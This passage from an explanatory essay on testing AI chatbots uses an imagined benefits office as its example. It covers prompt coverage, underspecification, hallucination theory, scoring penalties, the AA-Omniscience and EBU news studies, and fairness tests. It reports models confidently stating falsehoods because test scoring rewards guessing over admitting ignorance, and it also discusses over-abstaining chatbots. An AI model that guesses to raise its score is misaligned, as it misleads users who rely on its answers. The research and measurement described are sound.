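A newer approach counts requirements. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, designed it for programs that a language model writes from a description, the prompt. Their method splits the prompt into separate requirements. For each test, a language model reads the whole prompt and estimates how likely it is that the test follows from it. A low probability means high "surprise". The method then makes the model give extra weight to one requirement and measures the surprise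 again. The test covers requirement *R* if

surprise with *R* emphasised − surprise without emphasis < τ

where τ is a threshold of zero or below. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

One example is a function that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, and return −1 if *n* is larger than *m*. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of this version, so line coverage is 100%. A third test, with *n* larger than *m*, exposes the fault but runs no additional line, so a tester who relied on line coverage would consider it redundant. Prompt coverage would show that the first two tests miss a requirement.

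On two sets of programming problems, tests guided by prompt coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. Even with prompt coverage, the tests missed roughly half the faults. The experiments tested generated code, not chatbots' answers, and each test still needed a correct expected result. Prompt coverage also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the rule about Easter Monday.

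*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that there is still no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Teams pick unusual cases from experience, group similar user queries and choose one from each group, or set a tolerable failure rate. These methods are sensible, but two teams that use them can't easily compare their results.

### Equal scores, different models

Machine-learning engineers also test against a list of expected answers. They set some data aside before training a model, then compare the trained model's answers on this held-out data with the correct ones. The score estimates how often the model will be right on new data of the same kind.

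An AI system can get a perfect score on a test and still make errors in use. If a chatbot answers 200 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a year would get about 750 wrong. This calculation assumes that future questions resemble those in the sample.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that a model's score on held-out examples may give little indication of how it will behave on inputs unlike those examples. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models with about equally good held-out scores. A single equation with two unknowns has the same problem. Both *x* = 5, *y* = 5 and *x* = 9, *y* = 1 satisfy *x* + *y* =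 10, so checking the sum can't distinguish them, but anyone who uses *x* on its own will get different results.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising what is in a picture. The copies had the same design, data and training procedure, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On pictures not used in training, they averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so an engineer would have considered them interchangeable.

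The researchers then used heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, unsurprisingly, since these were much harder. More importantly, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so a fairly good copy scored about 22% and a fairly poor one about 17%. Scores on the normal pictures did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

A more familiar kind of failure comes from misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the suspicious ones. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn to rely on the ink too. With underspecification, however, retraining can produce a model with different weaknesses, so a team has to repeat its tests on each new version.

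The researchers found the same problem in BiT, a larger network trained on 300 million pictures. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on pictures with altered contrast, where the figures were 1.9 points for BiT and 0.8 for ResNet-50. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. In BERT, an early language model, the random seed also affected how much a copy relied on gender stereotypes.

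Some of the same researchers later helped to release the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT that differ in their random seed, so that anyone could check whether a finding held for more than one of them. Few organisations could afford to train today's largest models many times to compare the results, so the direct evidence comes from smaller ones. That evidence is still a good reason for caution when a supplier replaces one model with another. Two models that each answer 480 of the office's 500 stored questions correctly may still differ on misspelt questions or on messages that contain two questions. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for every important behaviour that the held-out score does not guarantee.

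### Did older software not have the same problem?

Engineers who worked on simulations, compilers or search engines may find this familiar. A simulation of the air flow around a new aircraft wing has no answer key, because the wing doesn't exist yet. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine, has to handle programs nobody has written yet. A search engine picks ten links from billions, and nobody can prove they are the right ten. People tested all of these anyway, and on this view a chatbot is another non-testable program.

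Software testers already have ways to check programs without a list of expected answers. They can run several compilers on the same program and investigate any disagreement. Pei and colleagues borrowed this method, and they note that it had already found logic errors in a wide variety of conventional software. Testers of search engines can check that a narrower query doesn't return more results, a technique called metamorphic testing. Five years before ChatGPT, there were already enough techniques for non-testable systems to fill a long survey article (Patel and Hierons, 2017). A team that tests a chatbot should start from this work.

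But the older programs could usually be checked against a definite standard. When two compilers give different results, an engineer can normally look up the programming language's definition to find out which is wrong. A simulation has equations, and its developers can test it on simple cases that they can solve by hand. The chatbot has a rule of this kind for the appeal period, but not for how much sympathy to show someone who has quarrelled with a sister. Search engines are the closest precedent, since whether a link is relevant was always a matter of judgement.

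The range of acceptable answers is also wider. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* calls correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request can have many acceptable responses. What is acceptable may depend on the context and who is asking, so a product manager and a technical lead might need different answers to the same question. Some simulations also give varying results, but their developers can often work out how those results should be distributed.

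With agents, the final answer may not be the right thing to check. Suppose the office's agent files an appeal correctly but opens another claimant's medical records in the process. Its last message, "Your appeal has been filed", matches the expected answer. The fault appears only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that trajectories can run to 50 or 200 steps, and that a mistake at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50. Monitoring tools record trajectories, but developers seldom turn what they find there into automated tests.

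Language models have also changed where verdicts come from. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the oracle, and asked of each study what a tester would cite to defend a pass or a fail. They distinguish seven sources of authority. Six have counterparts in the survey by Barr and colleagues, and the seventh, which is new, is the model's own knowledge. The seven sources would apply to the chatbot's false reply of "90 days" as follows.

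| Source of authority | Example at the benefits office | Verdict on "90 days" |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The written 30-day rule | Fail |
| A person | A caseworker reads the reply | Fail, if the caseworker knows the rule |
| The present system | A reply recorded from the chatbot today | Pass, because the error is already in the recording |
| An earlier version | Last month's chatbot | Pass, if it made the same error |
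| A separate system | A second chatbot | Pass, if both use the same outdated leaflet |
| Obvious signs of failure | No crash and no empty reply | Pass |
| A language model's own knowledge | A model decides without seeing the rule | Unpredictable |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the verdict needed no specification. This is useful because most everyday software has no detailed specification, but it leaves a tester with less to rely on when someone disputes the result. In 17 studies, the verdict rested mainly on the model's own knowledge, and Mughal and Bilal warn that such an oracle can be wrong without any sign of it. They rank the sources by conceptual argument, not by measured error rates. The review covers language models that test other software, not tests of language models themselves. The question still applies to a chatbot, perhaps even more strongly, because a second model may have learned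 the same false "90 days" from the same web pages.

The reviewed studies mention 38 cases of oracles that are too weak and 11 of oracles that are too strict. Part of the difference may come from what researchers choose to report. Only 13 studies checked their oracle by planting faults to see whether it caught them. A team soon notices an oracle that is too strict, because correct replies keep failing, but it has little reason to investigate a test that passes.

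## Why do language models state falsehoods confidently, and how do tests encourage it?

Suppose the benefits office's chatbot has learned nothing reliable about the appeal period. It can abstain by replying "I don't know", or it can guess. If the test's stored answer is "30 days", abstaining earns no marks and neither does "90 days", so the chatbot loses nothing by guessing and may turn out to be right. But a claimant who reads "90 days" may miss the deadline, whereas "I don't know" would probably have led them to ask a caseworker.

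Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of marking is a main reason hallucinations persist. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in January, June and July, but Kalai was born in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

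Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to be more useful, for instance with reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining causes errors even if every document is true, and that post-training leaves many of them in place because of how people grade models.

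### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

A model that has read only true statements can still produce false ones. To show why, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. A base model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a threshold (1 divided by the number of possible errors), the statement counts as "valid". They then prove that

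error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model labels every date invalid. This is incorrect only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the model misclassifies 50% of the test. δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model picks a date at random, its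 actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

The proof requires δ to be small, and there is good reason to expect this after pretraining. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, though the match was worse after post-training.

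This result applies only to models that fit the general patterns of language well. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats true documents word for word, but both are poor at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and decline the rest.

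The link with sorting is useful because researchers have studied sorting errors for decades and know many of their causes. Sometimes the model is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Sometimes the training text is wrong, and the model repeats the mistake. Errors about birthdays are harder to fix with a better-suited model or corrected text, because reasoning can't reveal a date the model never learned.

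### Facts that appear only once

Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and large models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's birthday may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model can be expected to be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts.

The number of facts the model has seen only once helps estimate how many it has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only bird of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. In the same way, many facts that appear once in the training data suggest that many more are missing, and a model asked about a missing birthday has no basis for an answer.

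The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the estimate. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ (number of possible wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers. If δ is zero and *N* is 100 million, a 20% share of single facts guarantees an error rate of about 18%. With only a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%. The simple version of the rule is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

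The theorem also makes strong assumptions. Each correct answer must be random and unrelated to the others, there must be only one way to write it, and users must ask about the same mix of facts as the training text contains. Birthdays fit these assumptions fairly well, but an appeal period fits less well because a model could learn that such periods are often 30 days and make a sensible guess.

The training text must also be true. Kalai and colleagues expect false text to raise the error rate, which seems right if "error" means a false statement. Some of the theory behind their work defines it differently. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no separate notion of truth, so a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain. If that source includes an outdated leaflet that gives 90 days, a chatbot that repeats "90 days"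 is not hallucinating by this definition, although a tester at the benefits office would still have to fail the reply.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

These results cover base models. A developer can use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but the model then loses the calibration that pretraining produced. Kalai and colleagues think developers have made limited progress in teaching models to abstain because the tests they compete on give no credit for it.

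Most tests of language models measure accuracy, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is only 1%, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points and a correct one still earns 1, a model with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing. Abstaining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice.

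In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right and the penalty for an error is *k*, the expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. A tester who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for an error | Expected points if 30% sure | Expected points if 80% sure |
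|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Above 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Above 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Above 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

Several Indian entrance exams use or have used penalties of this kind, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, but they are rare in the tests that AI companies quote. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine marked every answer right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies from 1 to 10. Judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" could score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

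Researchers had already built special tests for hallucination, many of which penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help much, because a developer whose model learns to abstain may score higher on one such test but lower on nine others that get more attention. Kalai and colleagues instead want the main tests to state a confidence threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and giving the penalty for an error. A tester could then vary the threshold and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

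Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under accuracy scoring, but not that accuracy scoring is why today's models guess. Establishing that would require post-training two copies of a model, one with penalties for confident errors and one without, and comparing how often they made things up. Kalai and colleagues report no such experiment. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and an explanation based on public leaderboards spreads the responsibility across the whole field. OpenAI chooses its own reward signals and could penalise confident errors in training regardless of how leaderboards score them. But a company that did this alone would probably see its published scores fall, so the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe is real.

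### A test that takes points off

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) on this idea. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has a short, exact answer. The company has published only 10% of the questions so developers can't train their models on the rest.

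The model under test has no search tool and is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply, though like any automatic grader it can make mistakes. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

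The benchmark produces three scores from these grades. If *c* replies are correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then

accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Each error deducts one point, so by the rule above a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

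Consider two invented models that answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 36 | 5 |
| Abstained | 4 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |
| Net score | 24 | 45 |

Model A has higher accuracy, either because it has learned more or because it guesses well, but Model B has a much higher net score. More than a third of Model A's answers are false (36 of 96), compared with about one in eleven of Model B's (5 of 55).

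### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score, 4.8, because it guessed less.

Models have improved quickly since then. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis later recorded GPT-6 Astra with the best net score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the best accuracy, 67%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Even on this harder set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

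Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, since 79 − 12 = 67. About 21 questions per 100 did not get a correct answer, including those 12, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. OpenAI's newest models have similar rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Google's models have much lower rates, with 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, and Gemini 4 Argon.

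GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and abstained or was partly right on the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar rate, but wrong answers make up only about 13% of its right and wrong answers combined.

A low hallucination rate can be misleading too. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. A user who trusted every answer would have been misled more often than not, even though the model guessed much less readily than today's leading models.

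The hallucination rate is also a rather harsh measure of a model that knows a lot. Under the benchmark's penalty, a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of each answer should answer every question. Out of 100 questions, it would get 90 right and 10 wrong, for a net score of 80, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained. Some of the 59% may therefore come from reasonable bets. The three published scores can't show how much, because none of them measures the model's confidence.

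AA-Omniscience now counts towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since developers care about that ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the benchmark as one of nine in the index, which Gemini 4 Carbon led in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Gemini 4 Argon's higher position partly to fewer hallucinations. Fewer hallucinations can therefore raise a model's rank, but the two models now at the top, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have hallucination rates near 60%. Their knowledge and their results on the other tests outweighed those rates.

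### Errors in answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants in conditions closer to everyday use than a benchmark of hard questions without a search tool. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used a core set of 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster began its questions by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

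The broadcasters collected the responses in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 responses to the core questions, checking each one for accuracy, sourcing, context, confusion of opinion with fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Problem | Share of responses with a significant issue |
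|---|---|
| Any of the criteria | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including misquotation | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |

The 20% figure is the one to compare with hallucination, but it includes outdated information as well as invented details, according to the EBU's press release (2025). An assistant that gives last week's death toll has made an error that matters to the reader, but it may have reported its source correctly.

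Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Facts that change quickly also caused more trouble than settled ones. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of responses about the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of responses to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

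The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added. That is about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025. This fits the claim that developers have trained models to answer no matter what, though a company might also discourage refusals because customers dislike them. Although the assistants refused less often, BBC journalists found significant issues in a smaller share of responses, 37% compared with 51% in the earlier study.

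The study is a limited measure of how often assistants are wrong. The 2,709 responses came from only 30 questions, many of them about disputed or fast-moving events. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting probably made sourcing harder than in an ordinary query. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how the assistants use their work, so they are not neutral judges. The models behind these products have changed a great deal since mid-2025. The 45% figure is therefore not a reliable error rate for today's assistants, but the study is still good evidence that serious faults were common in products used by millions of people.

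### How large should the penalty be?

A test that punishes errors can encourage models to decline too many questions. If the benefits office's chatbot answered every question with "Please call us", it would never mislead anyone, but it would be useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own benchmark. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

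No model in their first set of results came near that. Even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. But abstaining improves the hallucination rate much more easily than the net score. On the original questions, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. It is a very small model, and such models tend to know less, so it most likely declined to answer nearly every question. A company that chose its chatbot by hallucination rate alone could end up with one that rarely states falsehoods but is of little use. The best net scores are now far above zero, so a model that abstained from everything would no longer rank high by net score.

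A harder objection is that the right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does. A programmer with tests ready to run loses a few seconds to a wrong piece of code, and may find a partly right one useful. But a wrong answer can do serious harm to a patient who asks how many tablets are safe to take. Suppose the benefits office decides that one wrong deadline does as much harm as 99 correct answers do good. The penalty should then be 99, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

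Rankings can change with the penalty for wrong answers. In the comparison above, Model A gets ten more questions right than Model B and 31 more wrong, so Model B scores higher whenever the penalty is more than 10/31, or about a third, of the credit for a correct answer. Most offices that give legal or medical information would set the penalty far higher. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz, and will check the answers anyway, might set it lower and choose Model A. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of AA-Omniscience could deduct half a point instead of one, which would also make abstaining from every question less attractive.

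Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the question and the user. They propose stating the threshold openly, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A model that can adjust to any stated threshold could then do well on all of them. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains will do well under a heavy penalty and one that often guesses will do well under a light penalty, so developers can't be sure which to aim for. AA-Omniscience does this only in part, because its instructions state that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not that an error loses exactly one point.

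A threshold is easier to set for one product than for a general benchmark. The benefits office knows roughly what its users ask and what happens if they get a wrong answer. It could penalize wrong answers about deadlines heavily and wrong answers about opening hours lightly, then count abstentions separately to check that the chatbot still answers enough questions to be useful.

Some replies fit none of the three categories. "It is probably 30 days, but check your decision letter" gives the claimant something useful and a way to confirm it. The AA-Omniscience grading rules count a reply as not attempted if it admits ignorance and then mentions two possible names, even if one is right. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since otherwise a model could get credit by listing every candidate. In a chatbot, a hedged reply may be the best one available.

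### When the model can look things up

Many chatbots can now search the web or a company's own documents instead of relying on what they learned in training. A chatbot asked for a birthday that appeared in a single obituary can answer correctly if its search finds the obituary. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. AA-Omniscience allows no tools, so a high hallucination rate on it may exaggerate the errors that users of a chatbot with search would see.

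Search doesn't change the incentive to guess, though. If it finds nothing useful and the test counts only correct answers, guessing is still the best strategy. Search also doesn't help much when the error lies in the model's reasoning, as with the letters in "DEEPSEEK". Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to work out what an abbreviation means before looking it up. They also argue that if a model is poor at judging what it knows, it will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should.

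The news study shows that answers with sources can still be wrong. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented remarks from one of the station's comedy segments as serious reporting. It also altered a quotation. The link it gave for the segment led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the response. Readers might reasonably have trusted the answer more because it cited sources.

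A model can also report its source correctly and still be wrong. If a search returns the benefits office's out-of-date leaflet, the chatbot has good reason to be confident in "90 days", so a heavier penalty for errors would do little to prevent that reply. The office's testers would have to check the documents as well as the model.

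## How can a system serve some groups worse when each answer passes on its own?

Suppose the benefits office has replaced its out-of-date leaflet, and the chatbot now gives the right appeal period. Two claimants in the same position ask what they can do about a refusal. The chatbot tells the first, "You have 30 days to appeal, and a free adviser can help you with the form." It tells the second, "You have 30 days to appeal." Both replies are true, and a caseworker who read either one alone would pass it. But if the chatbot usually mentions the adviser to claimants with English names and seldom to those with foreign names, it serves claimants with foreign names worse.

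A group gap is a difference in error rate, refusal rate or answer quality between groups of users. A test that looks at one output can't detect a gap, because it appears only across a set of outputs. A tester has to sort many replies by group and compare them, or ask the same question on behalf of different people.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose the office accepts a chatbot that gives wrong answers to no more than 6% of questions. Fluent English speakers ask 95% of the questions and get wrong answers 4% of the time. People who write in a second language ask the other 5% and get wrong answers 24% of the time. The overall error rate is

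0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.8% + 1.2% = 5%

so the chatbot passes. If the office receives 50,000 questions a year, 2,500 come from the smaller group and 600 of those get a wrong answer. That group's error rate could rise to 44% before the overall rate reached the limit.

The average also affects what a team fixes. Reducing the larger group's error rate by one percentage point, from 4% to 3%, improves the overall rate as much as reducing the smaller group's by 19 points, from 24% to 5%. A team whose only target is the overall rate will probably work on the larger group's errors.

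The remedy is to measure each group separately and set a limit for each. That requires knowing each user's group and having enough questions from each to measure a gap between groups. A random sample of 500 questions would include only about 25 from the smaller group here.

### Which rate should be equal?

Once the office has separate figures for each group, it still has to decide which ones to compare. Suppose it uses a tool to flag claims that probably contain a mistake, and it doesn't pay a flagged claim until a caseworker has checked it. The tool processes 1,000 claims from each of two districts. Half the northern claims contain a mistake, but only a fifth of the southern ones do.

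| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a mistake | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Claims without a mistake | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (share of mistakes not flagged) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of correct claims flagged) | 20% | 5% |

The tool's developer could reasonably call it fair, because its flags are equally reliable in both districts and it catches the same share of mistakes in each. But among people who filled in the form correctly, northerners are four times as likely as southerners to wait for the money.

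The developer can't remove this difference by adjusting the tool while keeping the other two rates equal. The rates are tied together by arithmetic:

false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (1 − miss rate)

The base rate is the share of claims that contain a mistake. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, in the north and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, in the south. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags a correct claim or never catches a mistake. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, in a paper on tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2016 for tools that give risk scores.

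The office could equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. If it cut the northern rate to 5% and kept precision at 80%, the tool could flag only 25 correct claims and 100 mistaken ones there, so it would miss 80% of the north's mistakes. Raising the southern rate to 20% would delay another 120 correct claims without helping anyone in the north. A more accurate tool is the best option if the office can get one. With 95% precision and a 5% miss rate, the false positive rates would fall to 5% in the north and 1.25% in the south. The northern rate would still be four times as high, but far fewer people with correct claims would face delays.

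The base rates may be wrong. If caseworkers have always checked northern claims more carefully, they will have found more of the mistakes there, and the records will make the districts look more different than they are.

### Changing only the person

Another approach is an identity-swap test, which gives the system the same case twice, changing only the person's described identity, and compares the outputs. Because the cases are otherwise identical, differences in base rates don't affect the comparison. The tester also doesn't need to know the right answer, only that it should be the same for both people, which makes this a form of metamorphic testing.

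The idea behind such tests is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A system is counterfactually fair if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give the definition as

Pr(Ŷ*ₐ* = *o* | *Z* = *z*, *A* = *a*) = Pr(Ŷ*ₐ′* = *o* | *Z* = *z*, *A* = *a*)

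Here *A* is the protected attribute, such as sex, and *Z* is everything else the system observes about the person. Ŷ*ₐ* is the system's output if the attribute is *a*, and Ŷ*ₐ′* is its output if the attribute had been *a′*. The two sides must match for every possible outcome *o*. If a woman with a certain work record has a 60% chance of getting a loan, her chance must also have been 60% if she had been a man.

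Kusner's definition uses a causal model, in which changing someone's race could also change things that race influences, such as where the person lives. A swap test replaces one word in the prompt and leaves the address unchanged. A system could therefore pass the test and still disadvantage a group by giving lower scores to people from the postcodes where its members tend to live.

The wording of free text varies anyway, so Demir and colleagues ask instead whether the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone stay roughly the same.

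Testers can now get ready-made swaps from *SCOPE*, a data set by Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) with 120,640 pairs of prompts that cover nine kinds of bias. One pair asks how "ease of employment" affects men and how it affects women. A truthful reply might well differ between the two, since men and women can face different conditions at work. A tester who uses such a collection still has to check whether the answers to each pair should match.

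Some replies will also change by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of runs with the same prompt. If swapping a patient's sex changed 8% of that agent's decisions, the tester would have no evidence that sex was the cause.

### No refusals, but a different tone

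Many older fairness tests counted refusals. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after a model agrees to help. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and put a short description of the user before each one, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The descriptions combined two ages, two sexes and two origins (born in the United States or an immigrant), so each request had eight versions. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), answered each version once, in a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words.

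Neither model refused any request. The researchers then measured tone with software that scores how positive a text is, and counted polite phrases, discouraging words and hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-4 hedged most with younger men (0.73 hedges per 100 words for those born in the US and 0.77 for immigrants) and least with older women born in the US (0.40). On a scale from −1 to 1 for positive tone, Llama's replies scored 0.55 for older immigrant women and 0.75 for younger immigrant men.

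The evidence for these gaps is weak. Eight identities make 28 pairs, and the researchers compared each pair on four measures, which makes 112 comparisons per model. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce five or six "significant" results for each model. The paper's main findings have p-values of 0.012, 0.033 and 0.047, with no correction for the number of comparisons, and Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call the results exploratory. The differences are also small, at less than one extra hedge per reply. It isn't clear that hedging is worse service, since someone early in a career may benefit from more cautious advice. The design is still useful, because a test that counted only refusals would have found no difference between the groups.

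### Users with less schooling or less fluent English

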